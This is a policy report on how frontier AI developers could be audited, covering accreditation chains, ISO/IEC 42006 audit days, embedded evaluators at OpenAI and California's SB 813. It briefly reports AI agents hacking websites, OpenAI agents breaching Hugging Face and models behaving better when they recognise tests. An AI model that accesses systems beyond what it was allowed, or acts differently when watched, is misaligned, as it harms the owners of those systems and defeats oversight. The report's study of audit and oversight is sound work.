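# Accreditation and On-Site Verification in Third-Party Audits of AI Developers

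## What accreditation, certification and on-site verification mean

A third-party audit is a check of a company's claims or practices by an organisation that is neither the company nor its customer. Such audits are routine in finance, manufacturing and medicine, and their terminology is well established. In certification, an outside organisation, called a certifying body, audits a company against a written standard and issues a certificate. In accreditation, an accreditation body assesses the certifying body and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. On-site verification means that the auditor examines the company's premises, internal systems and original records, and talks to its staff, instead of relying on documents the company sends.

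In 2026 governments and companies began applying this vocabulary to frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Usage is still loose. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems. A developer can therefore truthfully announce an "independent assessment" while giving readers little idea of what the assessor checked.

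### One claim and the checks above it

Suppose a developer states that its unreleased models run only inside an isolated network, which has no connection to the public internet or to other organisations' computers. The claim matters because an unreleased model may be good at hacking, for example, before anyone knows how to contain it. Recent events also make the claim hard to take on trust. During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, as Jefferson Public Radio reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls that breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according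 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The developer's own engineers know the most about its controls, because they can read the firewall rules, list the machines and look up who asked for an exception. They can still be wrong, because a model may be running somewhere they did not consider. ITPro has traced "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single outside testing firm, Irregular. The developer also has a commercial reason to describe its controls generously, which is why people want an auditor.

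The auditor first has to make the sentence testable by settling whether half-trained versions count as unreleased models, whether "run" covers employees' everyday use as well as training and testing, and whether a network with a list of approved outside addresses is still isolated. Because the sentence includes the word "only", one counterexample refutes it, and no sample short of the whole can prove it. If a developer has 400 separate computing environments and three of them have a forgotten route to the internet, an auditor who picks 20 at random will miss all three about 86% of the time. The auditor would need to check roughly 250 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. The audit's findings apply only within the agreed scope and up to the last day of the audit.

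An accreditation body examines the auditor. It can review the auditor's qualifications, methods, past reports and rules on conflicts of interest, and it can watch the auditor's staff during a real audit, a practice called witness assessment. It can learn from this that the auditor can check a network properly, but not whether the auditor took the same care at a different company the following month. It does not see the developer's network outside a witnessed audit. A government that licenses auditors has much the same limits, although it may be able to punish bad auditors.

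Someone then has to vet the accreditation body. In established industries, accreditation bodies review one another, or a government recognises one of them. Reviewers can check whether an accreditation body follows its own procedures, but they are three steps away from the firewall.

Evidence about the network therefore comes only from the bottom of the chain, where engineers and auditors examine machines. The higher links give outsiders reasons to believe the auditor's report. These are useful because few customers or legislators could judge the report themselves, but vetting cannot make up for an audit in which nobody examined the machines.

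### Auditing a company and testing a model

Much of the work outside evaluators do today is testing models rather than auditing companies. In a typical test, researchers give a system questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Some tests measure what the system can do, and others look for bad behaviour. OpenAI (2026), in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, presents such tests as additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. In a company audit, auditors check whether the developer's people and internal systems follow its policies.

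In a model test of the isolation claim, evaluators might put the unreleased model in a copy of the network and record whether it gets out. A good result would apply only to that model, in that copy, on those attempts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Even a perfect test would not show whether the developer keeps all its unreleased models inside the real network.

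A company audit has the opposite weakness, because an auditor could confirm that every firewall rule matches the policy without knowing that a capable model can find a way through. The claim seems to need both an audit and model testing, and testers don't always get enough time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but that it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more.

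Some projects combine the two. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research nonprofit is sending staff to OpenAI for six weeks to review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The tests cover model behaviour, but Transluce will judge the scope and quality of the testing.

### Ways of looking, from documents to permanent presence

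The shallowest form of audit is a desk review, in which the auditor reads what the company sends. For the isolation claim, that might be a security policy, a network diagram and some exported logs. A desk review can expose a missing policy or contradictory documents, but not an undocumented network connection.

Paper certification, in which a certificate rests on documents and does not show what the company does in practice, usually comes from desk reviews. For example, an invented developer, Larkfield, sends its certifying body a network policy, a diagram and the minutes of a meeting at which managers reviewed both. The auditor compares them with the standard, finds them complete and issues a certificate. Every document was genuine and nobody lied, but the diagram omitted a route to the internet that a Larkfield engineer had opened the previous autumn so that a model could download software.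 The risk of paper certification is greater when the certificate refers to a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation sets, follows and reviews its procedures but not how safe its product is.

In a remote session, an engineer shares a screen and runs the commands the auditor asks for, so the auditor can follow up a strange answer immediately. But the engineer still controls the keyboard, and the auditor has few ways to tell whether the system on the screen is the one being audited.

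An announced visit lets the auditor handle systems directly and question staff in person, but the company knows the date and can prepare. Visits also tend to be short. After the Hugging Face breach, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total after further invitations. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones is not a neutral source, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the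 admissions come from the investigators themselves.

An unannounced visit denies the company time to prepare. It works better for a factory than for a computer network, because an engineer can change a network's configuration in the time it takes the auditor to sign in. For software, the nearest equivalent is probably a standing right for auditors to query live systems whenever they choose. Both require either the company's advance consent or a law that compels access.

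The deepest form of on-site verification is permanent presence, where an embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an extended period with access to its internal systems. The evaluator can watch practice change from week to week and hear about exceptions that never reach a policy document. OpenAI's current programme is a partial version of this. In November 2026 the company announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", with a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

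Length of stay alone is a poor measure of an assessment's depth. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without the company's advance approval. In the same report, which came from NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. An assessor with an administrator's password could conceivably learn more about the network in one day than an assessor limited to approved contacts could in four months. The isolation claim might go unchecked in any case, because none of the four assignments ITPro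 describes is a check of where unreleased models run, although METR's assessment of monitoring comes close.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

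- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal and external checkers and makes sure repairs happen

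The isolation claim falls within the internal controls. Companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*.

The National Law Review points out that the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, which methods an auditor should use or whether anyone will publish the results. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor either. In the chain of checks, the Accord provides for a developer and an auditor but no body above them.

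Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that, as a result, two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring it, but her reading of the gaps matches the National Law Review's. OpenAI, for example, presents its programme as supporting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but holds that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Both judgments can be right, because the Accord sets no minimum for access.

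Officials and signatories met on 3 December to agree on dates, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to hold a first board committee review of compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the deadline for the standards they would naturally audit against.

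Probably no body yet accredits auditors for frontier safety specifically, though the public evidence is indirect and a small or very new scheme could have escaped notice. Desai describes accreditation as a useful way to verify an assessor's competence but names no scheme for frontier safety. An accreditation body also needs an agreed standard to assess auditors against, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports must include. Desai does mention a related scheme, a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and a partner, AIUC, that combines an established type of security examination with certification and quarterly retesting of AI agents. California has passed laws on standards for private verifiers and on a registry of evaluators.

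### Four views and four questions

Proposals for filling the gap fall into roughly four groups. Some people would extend the accreditation system that already vets certifying bodies in other industries to cover AI auditors. Others want governments to license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and revoke the licences of those that do poor work. Advocates of deep access care most about what auditors can see, and would place outside evaluators inside the developer with access to its systems close to that of an employee. A fourth group would give the job to government inspectors with legal powers to enter premises and demand records.

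They disagree partly about facts, and other industries have decades of experience with each arrangement. Does vetting certifiers keep worthless certificates off the market? Does an auditor's honesty depend more on who chooses and pays it than on who vetted it? How much must an auditor see on site before readers can rely on a favourable report? Do inspectors who work inside a company for months or years stay independent of it?

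## The case for extending existing accreditation to AI auditors

People who would extend existing accreditation to AI auditors start from a practical observation. Most industries already have institutions for vetting certifying bodies, and those institutions can take on a new subject without waiting for a new law. The proposal relies on four standards that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two international standards organisations, publish jointly:

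- 17011, for accreditation bodies
- 17021-1, for bodies that certify management systems of any kind
- 42001, for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI
- 42006, for bodies that certify companies against 42001

### How an accreditation body vets a certifying body

Under ISO/IEC 17011 (2017), accreditation begins with an application. The certifying body describes its legal status, staff and locations, and names the exact activities it wants accredited. It also signs an enforceable agreement giving the accreditation body access to its offices, records and personnel. If it audits at clients' premises, its contracts must require those clients to admit the accreditation body's assessors on request. An AI developer that buys an accredited certificate therefore agrees that a second group of outsiders may observe the audit.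 The accreditation body checks that it has people competent to assess the application, and it must reject an applicant that lies or conceals information.

The assessors then read the applicant's procedures. For example, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board for certifying bodies, lists the clauses of 17021-1 and 42006. The applicant writes beside each clause which of its documents meets the requirement, and the board's team marks compliance "yes" or "no" and adds comments. An accreditation body may stop the process at this point if the documents are poor.

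If the applicant's documents are good enough, an assessment team normally visits its offices. The team interviews staff and examines a sample of the applicant's work, which can include training records and the files of past audits. At a closing meeting, the team gives the applicant a written list of any failures to meet the standard. The applicant must analyse the cause of each failure and correct it by a deadline. The assessors may point out areas for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions, because they would then be assessing their own advice.

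Documents can't show how an auditor behaves in front of a client, so the accreditation body also sends an assessor to watch an audit, which is called a witness assessment. Suppose the client is Larkfield, the invented developer whose network diagram omitted a route to the internet. The assessor would notice if the auditor accepted the diagram without asking to see the live firewall rules, but would not look for the missing route. Certification bodies also know about the visit in advance because they have to arrange it, so the auditor has good reason to be careful that day.

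IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) sets the international rules on witnessing, which are mandatory for accreditation bodies that assess certifiers of management systems. In the Philippines, PAB's *The Accreditation Process* (2025) also requires the witnessed audit to take place within six months after the office assessment. Assessors may recommend accreditation only for the activities they witnessed in that time.

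Someone who took no part in the assessment makes the decision. Accreditation always covers a defined scope. For a certifying body, that scope must name the type of certification and the standards it may certify against, so a firm accredited only to certify quality management can't present itself as an accredited certifier of AI management.

After that, the accreditation body carries out a full reassessment at least every five years. It must also assess a sample of the scope at least every two years. It must normally visit at least that often too, though it may use another technique instead, such as a remote assessment, if it can justify the change. Complaints can trigger an extra assessment at any time.

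An accreditation body can suspend, withdraw or reduce the scope of a certifier's accreditation if the certifier fails to meet requirements, and it must publish suspensions and withdrawals. *Sanctions*, from the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, UKAS, describes suspension as temporary, usually lasting up to three months and in exceptional cases up to nine. ISO/IEC 17011 treats fraud more severely, requiring the accreditation body to begin withdrawal when there is evidence of fraud or deliberate falsehood. *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information, or Intentional Violation*, from the American accreditation body ANAB, repeats this rule.

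### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies undergo peer evaluation, in which assessors from other countries' bodies check whether they follow 17011 in practice. Regional groups organise much of this work, and a global organisation evaluates the groups. *International Recognition*, from IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, explains that a group without global recognition can't offer its members international acceptance.

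ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* traces the global organisation to a 2019 vote by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt with certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which dealt with laboratories. They founded it as a joint non-profit in 2024, and it took over their work on 1 January 2026. According to IAF (2026), a single mutual recognition arrangement will cover everything that the two earlier arrangements covered. UKAS told its customers that existing accreditations remain valid while a new mark replaces the old ones.

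Members of the arrangement treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. According to IAF/ILAC's *Multilateral Mutual Recognition Arrangements* (2013), a company with a certificate from an accredited body has a basis to seek acceptance of it abroad. Foreign governments and customers may still refuse it. An accreditation body that stops meeting 17011 risks losing its own recognition, which would devalue every certificate issued by the bodies it accredits. This sanction is strong in principle, but peers may be slow to use it because each of them is also evaluated in turn.

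### What a certifying body must do

Much of 17021-1 concerns impartiality. A certifying body may not sell management-system consultancy to anyone or carry out internal audits for the companies it certifies. If a related firm advised a client, the certifying body usually waits at least two years before certifying that client. It must also show that commercial pressure does not compromise its judgment, which is hard to do when the client pays the fee.

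The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study how the client has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they use interviews, observation and records to check whether the client has put the system into effect. People who did not conduct the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. The certifier returns at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system. In the third year, before the certificate expires, it audits the whole system again. If a client takes more than six months to fix a major failure found in an initial audit, the certifier must repeat stage 2.

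These rules also give clients considerable notice and some influence. The auditor and client agree on dates in advance, the client may object to particular auditors, and a guide accompanies each auditor unless both sides agree otherwise. The certifier can visit at short notice or unannounced to follow up on a complaint, a significant change or a suspension, but such visits are exceptional. Every report must include a disclaimer that the audit relied on a sample.

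ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adapts these requirements to AI, and the clauses that NABCB reproduces are more demanding in several places (ISO/IEC, 2025). Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, plus 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Certifiers may not outsource the work, and they need insurance or an equivalent in proportion to the client's turnover. For a client the size of OpenAI, that requirement could exclude all but very large certifiers.

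One added requirement is that the client must say before the audit whether it intends to withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit won't take place until they agree on access. This gives the certifier a clear duty to refuse an inadequate audit, but the certifier alone judges what is adequate, so a lenient one could accept a great deal of secrecy.

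The competence rules seem weak for frontier work. An auditor could meet the one-year requirement by helping a bank buy a chatbot. For up to two years after the year of publication, a team leader may also count experience with information-security audits in place of experience with AI audits. Certifiers can bring in technical experts to fill gaps, and an audit of a developer would probably depend on them.

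### How many days the auditors would get

Audit time depends on headcount, which the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) limits to people involved in the AI life cycle. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from Sensiba, a firm that works in this market, adds that support teams and contractors also count if their work affects the AI management system. The guide gives the number of auditor-days (one auditor's work for one day) for an initial audit and attributes the figures to 42006.

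Sensiba's table stops at 175 people. Every row for an "AI producer", a company responsible for the whole life cycle of an AI product, matches an older table in ISO/IEC 27006, the equivalent standard for information-security audits. The older table continues to more than 10,000 people and allots 23 audit days to an organisation of 3,000. If the AI standard follows the same progression, a producer with 3,000 people in scope would also get 23 days. Frontier developers also provide and use AI, and Sensiba's table gives companies with several roles about a third more time.

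| People in scope | Auditor-days, AI producer | Auditor-days, several roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 17.5 |
| 1,000 (estimate) | 18.5 | about 25 |
| 3,000 (estimate) | 23 | about 31 |

A developer with 3,000 staff would therefore get about 31 auditor-days if all of them counted, and about 25 if only 1,000 did. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, says it adjusts these base figures for the characteristics of the organisation and its AI systems, so a frontier developer would presumably get more.

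The number of days on site is harder to determine. One clause of 42006 ties the listed times to on-site work, which would put all 31 days at the developer. But the final draft has separate headings for on-site time and remote methods, and the information-security rules call for at least 70% of the time to be left for on-site work after planning and report-writing, which would be about 22 days. A range of 22 to 31 days seems reasonable. However, 17021-1 allows an "on-site" audit to include remote access to an electronic site that holds relevant information, so auditors could do some of that work without being at the developer in person.

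At eight hours a day, 31 days allows about five minutes per person in a company of 3,000, whereas a company of ten gets about five hours per person. The audit also has to cover the whole management system, from training data to complaints. If the team spent five days on the claim that unreleased models run only inside an isolated network, and checked the 250 or so computing environments needed for reasonable confidence, it would have about ten minutes for each. Apollo Research's team of six at OpenAI will spend roughly 500 person-days on a narrower assignment if its members work full time for four months.

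The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts a later surveillance audit at a third of the initial audit time, or about ten days a year in this example.

### What one developer's certificate attests

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification from Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB. The complete chain of company, accredited certifier, accreditation body and international arrangement therefore already exists for at least one frontier developer. Schellman issued the certificate about six months before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, so its auditors worked without the finished rules on AI audit competence.

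A certificate of this kind means that auditors examined a sample of evidence and concluded that the company had a working system for managing AI risks within a stated scope. The company must have assessed its risks, chosen controls for them, assigned responsibilities and reviewed the results. In Stage 2, auditors also test whether the company follows its own policies. If they do this properly, they give outsiders more assurance than a review of documents alone would.

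The certificate does not attest that any Claude model is safe. Under 17021-1, a certified company may not imply that the certifier has approved its products, and 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The 42001 standard also does not set a level of hacking ability at which a developer must isolate a model, or specify how strong the isolation must be. The company decides which controls it needs based on its own risk assessment and lists them in a statement of applicability. The certificate gives the version number of that statement, but a reader can't tell from the certificate which controls are listed. The audit report goes to the company, and the certifier must keep it confidential unless the company agrees to release it or the law requires disclosure.

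An audit under the current rules could miss misconfigurations like those ITPro traced to an outside testing firm. The auditor should check whether a developer's risk assessment covers services it buys from other organisations. But the auditor could find a sensible procedure for choosing and reviewing suppliers, and record that the developer follows it, without learning that a supplier had left a test environment connected to the internet. The certificate would be accurate, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about the connection from it.

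### Why its supporters would build on this system

Supporters can accept most of these limits, since they see the current certificate as a base to build on. Their best argument is that the accreditation system already has assessors who know how to recognise a conflict of interest, choose a sample of files and judge an auditor's questions. A new regulator would have to recruit and train them while the technology kept changing. Accreditation bodies can add AI by hiring specialists to work alongside their assessors, and 17011's procedure for adding a subject covers feasibility, expertise, training and consultation. NABCB's form for AI certifiers is dated April 2026, nine months after 42006 came out.

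The general idea has outside support. NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, gathered public comments on AI accountability while 42001 and 42006 were still drafts. Its report cites research by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, who drew on auditing in other sectors and concluded that experience there "strongly supports training, standardization, and accreditation for third-party AI auditors". The accountants' body AICPA told the agency that auditors should be subject to licensing, ethical standards and independent inspection of their work.

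Recognition across borders matters because frontier developers sell the same models almost everywhere. Without it, a developer might face a separate audit in each large market. The audit teams would compete for the same few experts, and each would ask for access to the same sensitive systems. UKAS describes cross-border recognition as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A developer facing one thorough audit has less reason to resist it, and fewer outsiders handle its secrets.

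The complaints process may be the most underrated part of the case. If the Larkfield engineer who opened the internet route later reads that the company holds a certificate, she can complain to the certifying body, which must investigate and consider whether the certified system works. If it dismisses her complaint, she can go to the accreditation body, which must also investigate and may send assessors. Under 17011, the accreditation body has to keep her identity from the certifier unless she agrees otherwise. Although the process is slow and doesn't protect her if her employer works out who complained, it already exists, and an outsider can use it without a lawyer.

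Some objections that NTIA collected apply to any system of credentials. If a few organisations control entry, they could shut out capable evaluators and worsen a shortage. Small research nonprofits do much of today's best work on frontier models, and they may lack the paperwork and insurance that 42006 calls for. Commenters also warned that auditors can meet every formal test of independence and still become beholden to the companies that pay them. Accredited certifiers have failed badly in other industries, so supporters need both a clear chain of institutions and evidence that vetting improves audits.

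### The missing standard

The main objection is that an accreditation body has nothing to assess frontier auditors against. ISO/IEC 17011 defines assessment as measuring competence against standards or similar documents for a defined scope, and the scope has to name those documents. No one could accredit an auditor today as "competent to judge whether a frontier developer is safe", because developers, auditors and governments have not agreed on what a safe developer has to do.

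If an accreditation body went ahead anyway and approved auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, which does exist, the public could also mistake the result for a verdict on catastrophic risk, even though the auditors had honestly assessed something else. A developer under pressure to appoint an external auditor might welcome this, because it would gain a respected symbol without anyone examining the controls people worry about most.

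Supporters can answer part of this, because 17011 does not limit accreditation to finished international standards. An accreditation body may also use other published requirements if competent people wrote them with interested parties involved and the body judges them suitable. Auditors under 42006 may already check a client against controls beyond those in 42001. A group of developers, evaluators and governments could therefore write a short set of requirements for one problem, such as isolating unreleased models. These requirements could define "unreleased" and "isolated", specify what share of environments an auditor must examine, and require the auditor to query live systems. An accreditation body could then test whether auditors apply them properly.

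Accreditation covers testing laboratories, inspection bodies and organisations that verify specific claims, as well as bodies that certify management systems. Verification seems a closer fit for the isolation claim than management-system certification, because the auditor would report on the claim itself instead of the procedures around it. To keep up with rapid change, an accredited body can use the "flexible scope" allowed by ISO/IEC 17011, which lets it update its methods within limits that the accreditation body has already approved.

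The reply works for controls that people can describe precisely. It is much weaker on whether a model would deceive its developers or how much dangerous capability is too much, because researchers still disagree about what to measure. Speed also remains a problem. ISO and IEC published 42001 in December 2023 and took another 19 months to publish the rules for its auditors, while frontier developers released several generations of models. A smaller group could write standards faster, but the companies under audit hold much of the necessary knowledge and would have an obvious interest in requirements they already meet. An accreditation body could conceivably adopt the minimum standards for internal controls that signatories of the White House Accord are due to have, provided people outside the companies had a real part in writing them.

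### The United Kingdom's choice

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. "Assurance" here means measuring and evaluating AI systems and communicating whether they deserve trust. The roadmap considers three ways to raise the quality of the firms that provide it: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use and accrediting the firms.

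The government chose to begin with the professionals. It said it would bring together a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and work on a skills framework, as groundwork for a later certification or registration scheme. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

Certifying people before processes or firms makes sense if the lack of agreed standards is the bottleneck. A person can demonstrate knowledge of machine learning, sampling and professional ethics before anyone has settled how to audit a frontier developer. Certifying a process requires the process to be reasonably stable, and accrediting a firm requires agreed criteria for its work. However, a qualified auditor in a badly run firm may still sign a poor report, and accrediting the firm would cover things that an individual's certificate can't, such as who owns the firm, how it handles complaints and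 whether a manager can overrule an auditor.

Accreditation for the narrower task of certifying AI management systems is already under way, although the profession has not yet formed. By April 2026, seven months after the roadmap, India's accreditation board had an application form for certifiers.

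## The case for state-licensed private verifiers

Accreditation bodies need a published standard before they can assess an auditor, and frontier safety does not have one yet. Supporters of state licensing would instead have the government decide what result it wants and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. The organisations would work out how to check, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that checked badly.

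### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they have since updated. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies accountable only to themselves. They propose that the law require a company to buy regulatory services from a private regulator licensed by the government. The company would choose its regulator, and regulators would compete for its business.

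A developer might claim that its unreleased models run only inside an isolated network. The government would set the required outcome, for example that no unreleased model may reach a computer outside the developer's control. One licensed verifier might install its own monitoring equipment on the network, while another might hire hackers to look for a way out. Larkfield, the invented developer with the forgotten internet route, could choose either verifier, and the government would not have to approve the technique in advance. If a model later escaped by that route, the government would investigate both Larkfield and the verifier. A verifier that had missed the route through carelessness could lose its licence, and all its clients would have to find another verifier.

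Accreditation bodies also vet private verifiers, but mainly check whether they follow proper procedures. In a regulatory market, the government judges verifiers by their results, and the law requires developers to have one.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored a California bill, SB 813, that would have rewarded developers for certification instead of requiring it. In an early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for keeping particular dangers at an acceptable level, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act beyond human control. The designated bodies would have certified models and decertified any that fell short. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would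 have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Developers that expected lawsuits would probably have paid well for that presumption, so a market for certification could have grown without a mandate.

### Why supporters expect it to keep pace

An agency that wrote detailed rules for testing network isolation would have to amend them whenever a new model could defeat the test. In the United States, amending a rule usually means publishing a draft, taking comments and perhaps defending the result in court. A private verifier could change its test the same week, without changing the outcome the law requires.

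Supporters also expect competition to improve the methods. A verifier with a tool that finds forgotten connections quickly can win clients by charging less or taking up less of the engineers' time. Private firms can offer salaries closer to what developers pay, which helps them compete for the same researchers. Several verifiers would also use different methods, so one bad method would not leave every developer unprotected. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised a later version of SB 813 as "flexible, market-based and future-oriented" in a letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators.

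Competition improves quality only if somebody can tell good verifiers from bad ones. Otherwise verifiers may compete on leniency, which is a large part of the case for government inspectors. The safeguard in a regulatory market is that verifiers can lose their licences, but the government can enforce this fairly only if it can observe failures. It can count car accidents, but serious failures at AI developers are hopefully much rarer. Suppose a careful verifier's client has a serious escape once in 20 years on average, and a careless verifier's client once in five. After three years with one client each, the careful verifier would have a clean record about 86% of the time, but even the careless one would have a clean record about 55% of the time.

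A government could do better by also counting smaller incidents, of which there have been many in 2026. It could also repeat a sample of each verifier's audits, or arrange with a developer to plant a fault and see whether the verifier finds it. These checks would make the market more credible, but the government would have to employ some of the technical experts that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

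### What California enacted

Legislators changed SB 813 a great deal before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. By June they had removed the presumption of reasonable care and replaced the attorney general with a seven-member commission. The commission would have set two standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for systems well above the legal minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge technical standards for every industry that uses AI. Legislators later removed the commission.

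The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the work to California's Government Operations Agency. An auditor that wants the title of independent verification organisation, or IVO, must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use. In setting criteria for the title, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment
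- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones
- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses and reaches its conclusions free of that company's control

The law keeps the part of the regulatory market that lets applicants propose their own methods, but it drops the required outcome. It does not require the agency to decide how safe a model must be or how strictly a developer must isolate it. The agency can assess whether a verifier is competent and honest, but it has no target to compare the results of the verifier's clients against.

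An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, though the IVO still has an incentive to please the client so that it is hired again.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, taking account of failures to follow standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. A verifier that approved Larkfield's network based on a diagram could well fall under the last of these. But the agency might never hear about it, because an IVO's annual report to the agency and the Legislature covers its methods, governance, funding and any changes to its application, and need not include what it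 found at its clients. Losing the designation would not by itself stop a firm from auditing, because SB 813 controls only the title.

The law explicitly does not require anyone who develops or operates an AI system to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It also gives IVOs no right of access, so an IVO will see only what its contract with the developer allows. California legislators had earlier dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. According to the committee's analysis, a draft of that law would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to any materials reasonably necessary.

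The remaining incentive is modest and applies in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A judge or jury can therefore weigh the audit without having to presume anything from it. In a briefing on Mondaq, a legal news site, a law firm calls the exact meaning unclear but expects that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Developers' lawyers will probably want to see how courts rule in a case or two before they recommend paying for an audit on that ground.

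The law also appropriates no money. Earlier versions let the state charge applicants fees, but the final version does not mention fees. Unless a later budget provides money, the agency will have to assess specialists in frontier AI with the staff it already has.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day, which creates a register of auditors and sets rules for their conduct. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to Mondaq. Such an audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law.

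OpenAI's arrangements with METR, Apollo Research and others may fall outside that definition, because they are mostly research into model behaviour and monitoring. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 would probably fall within it, because state law requires the developer to comply with its framework. The evaluators who know most about frontier models may therefore not have to register, while a consultant who checks paperwork against SB 53 would.

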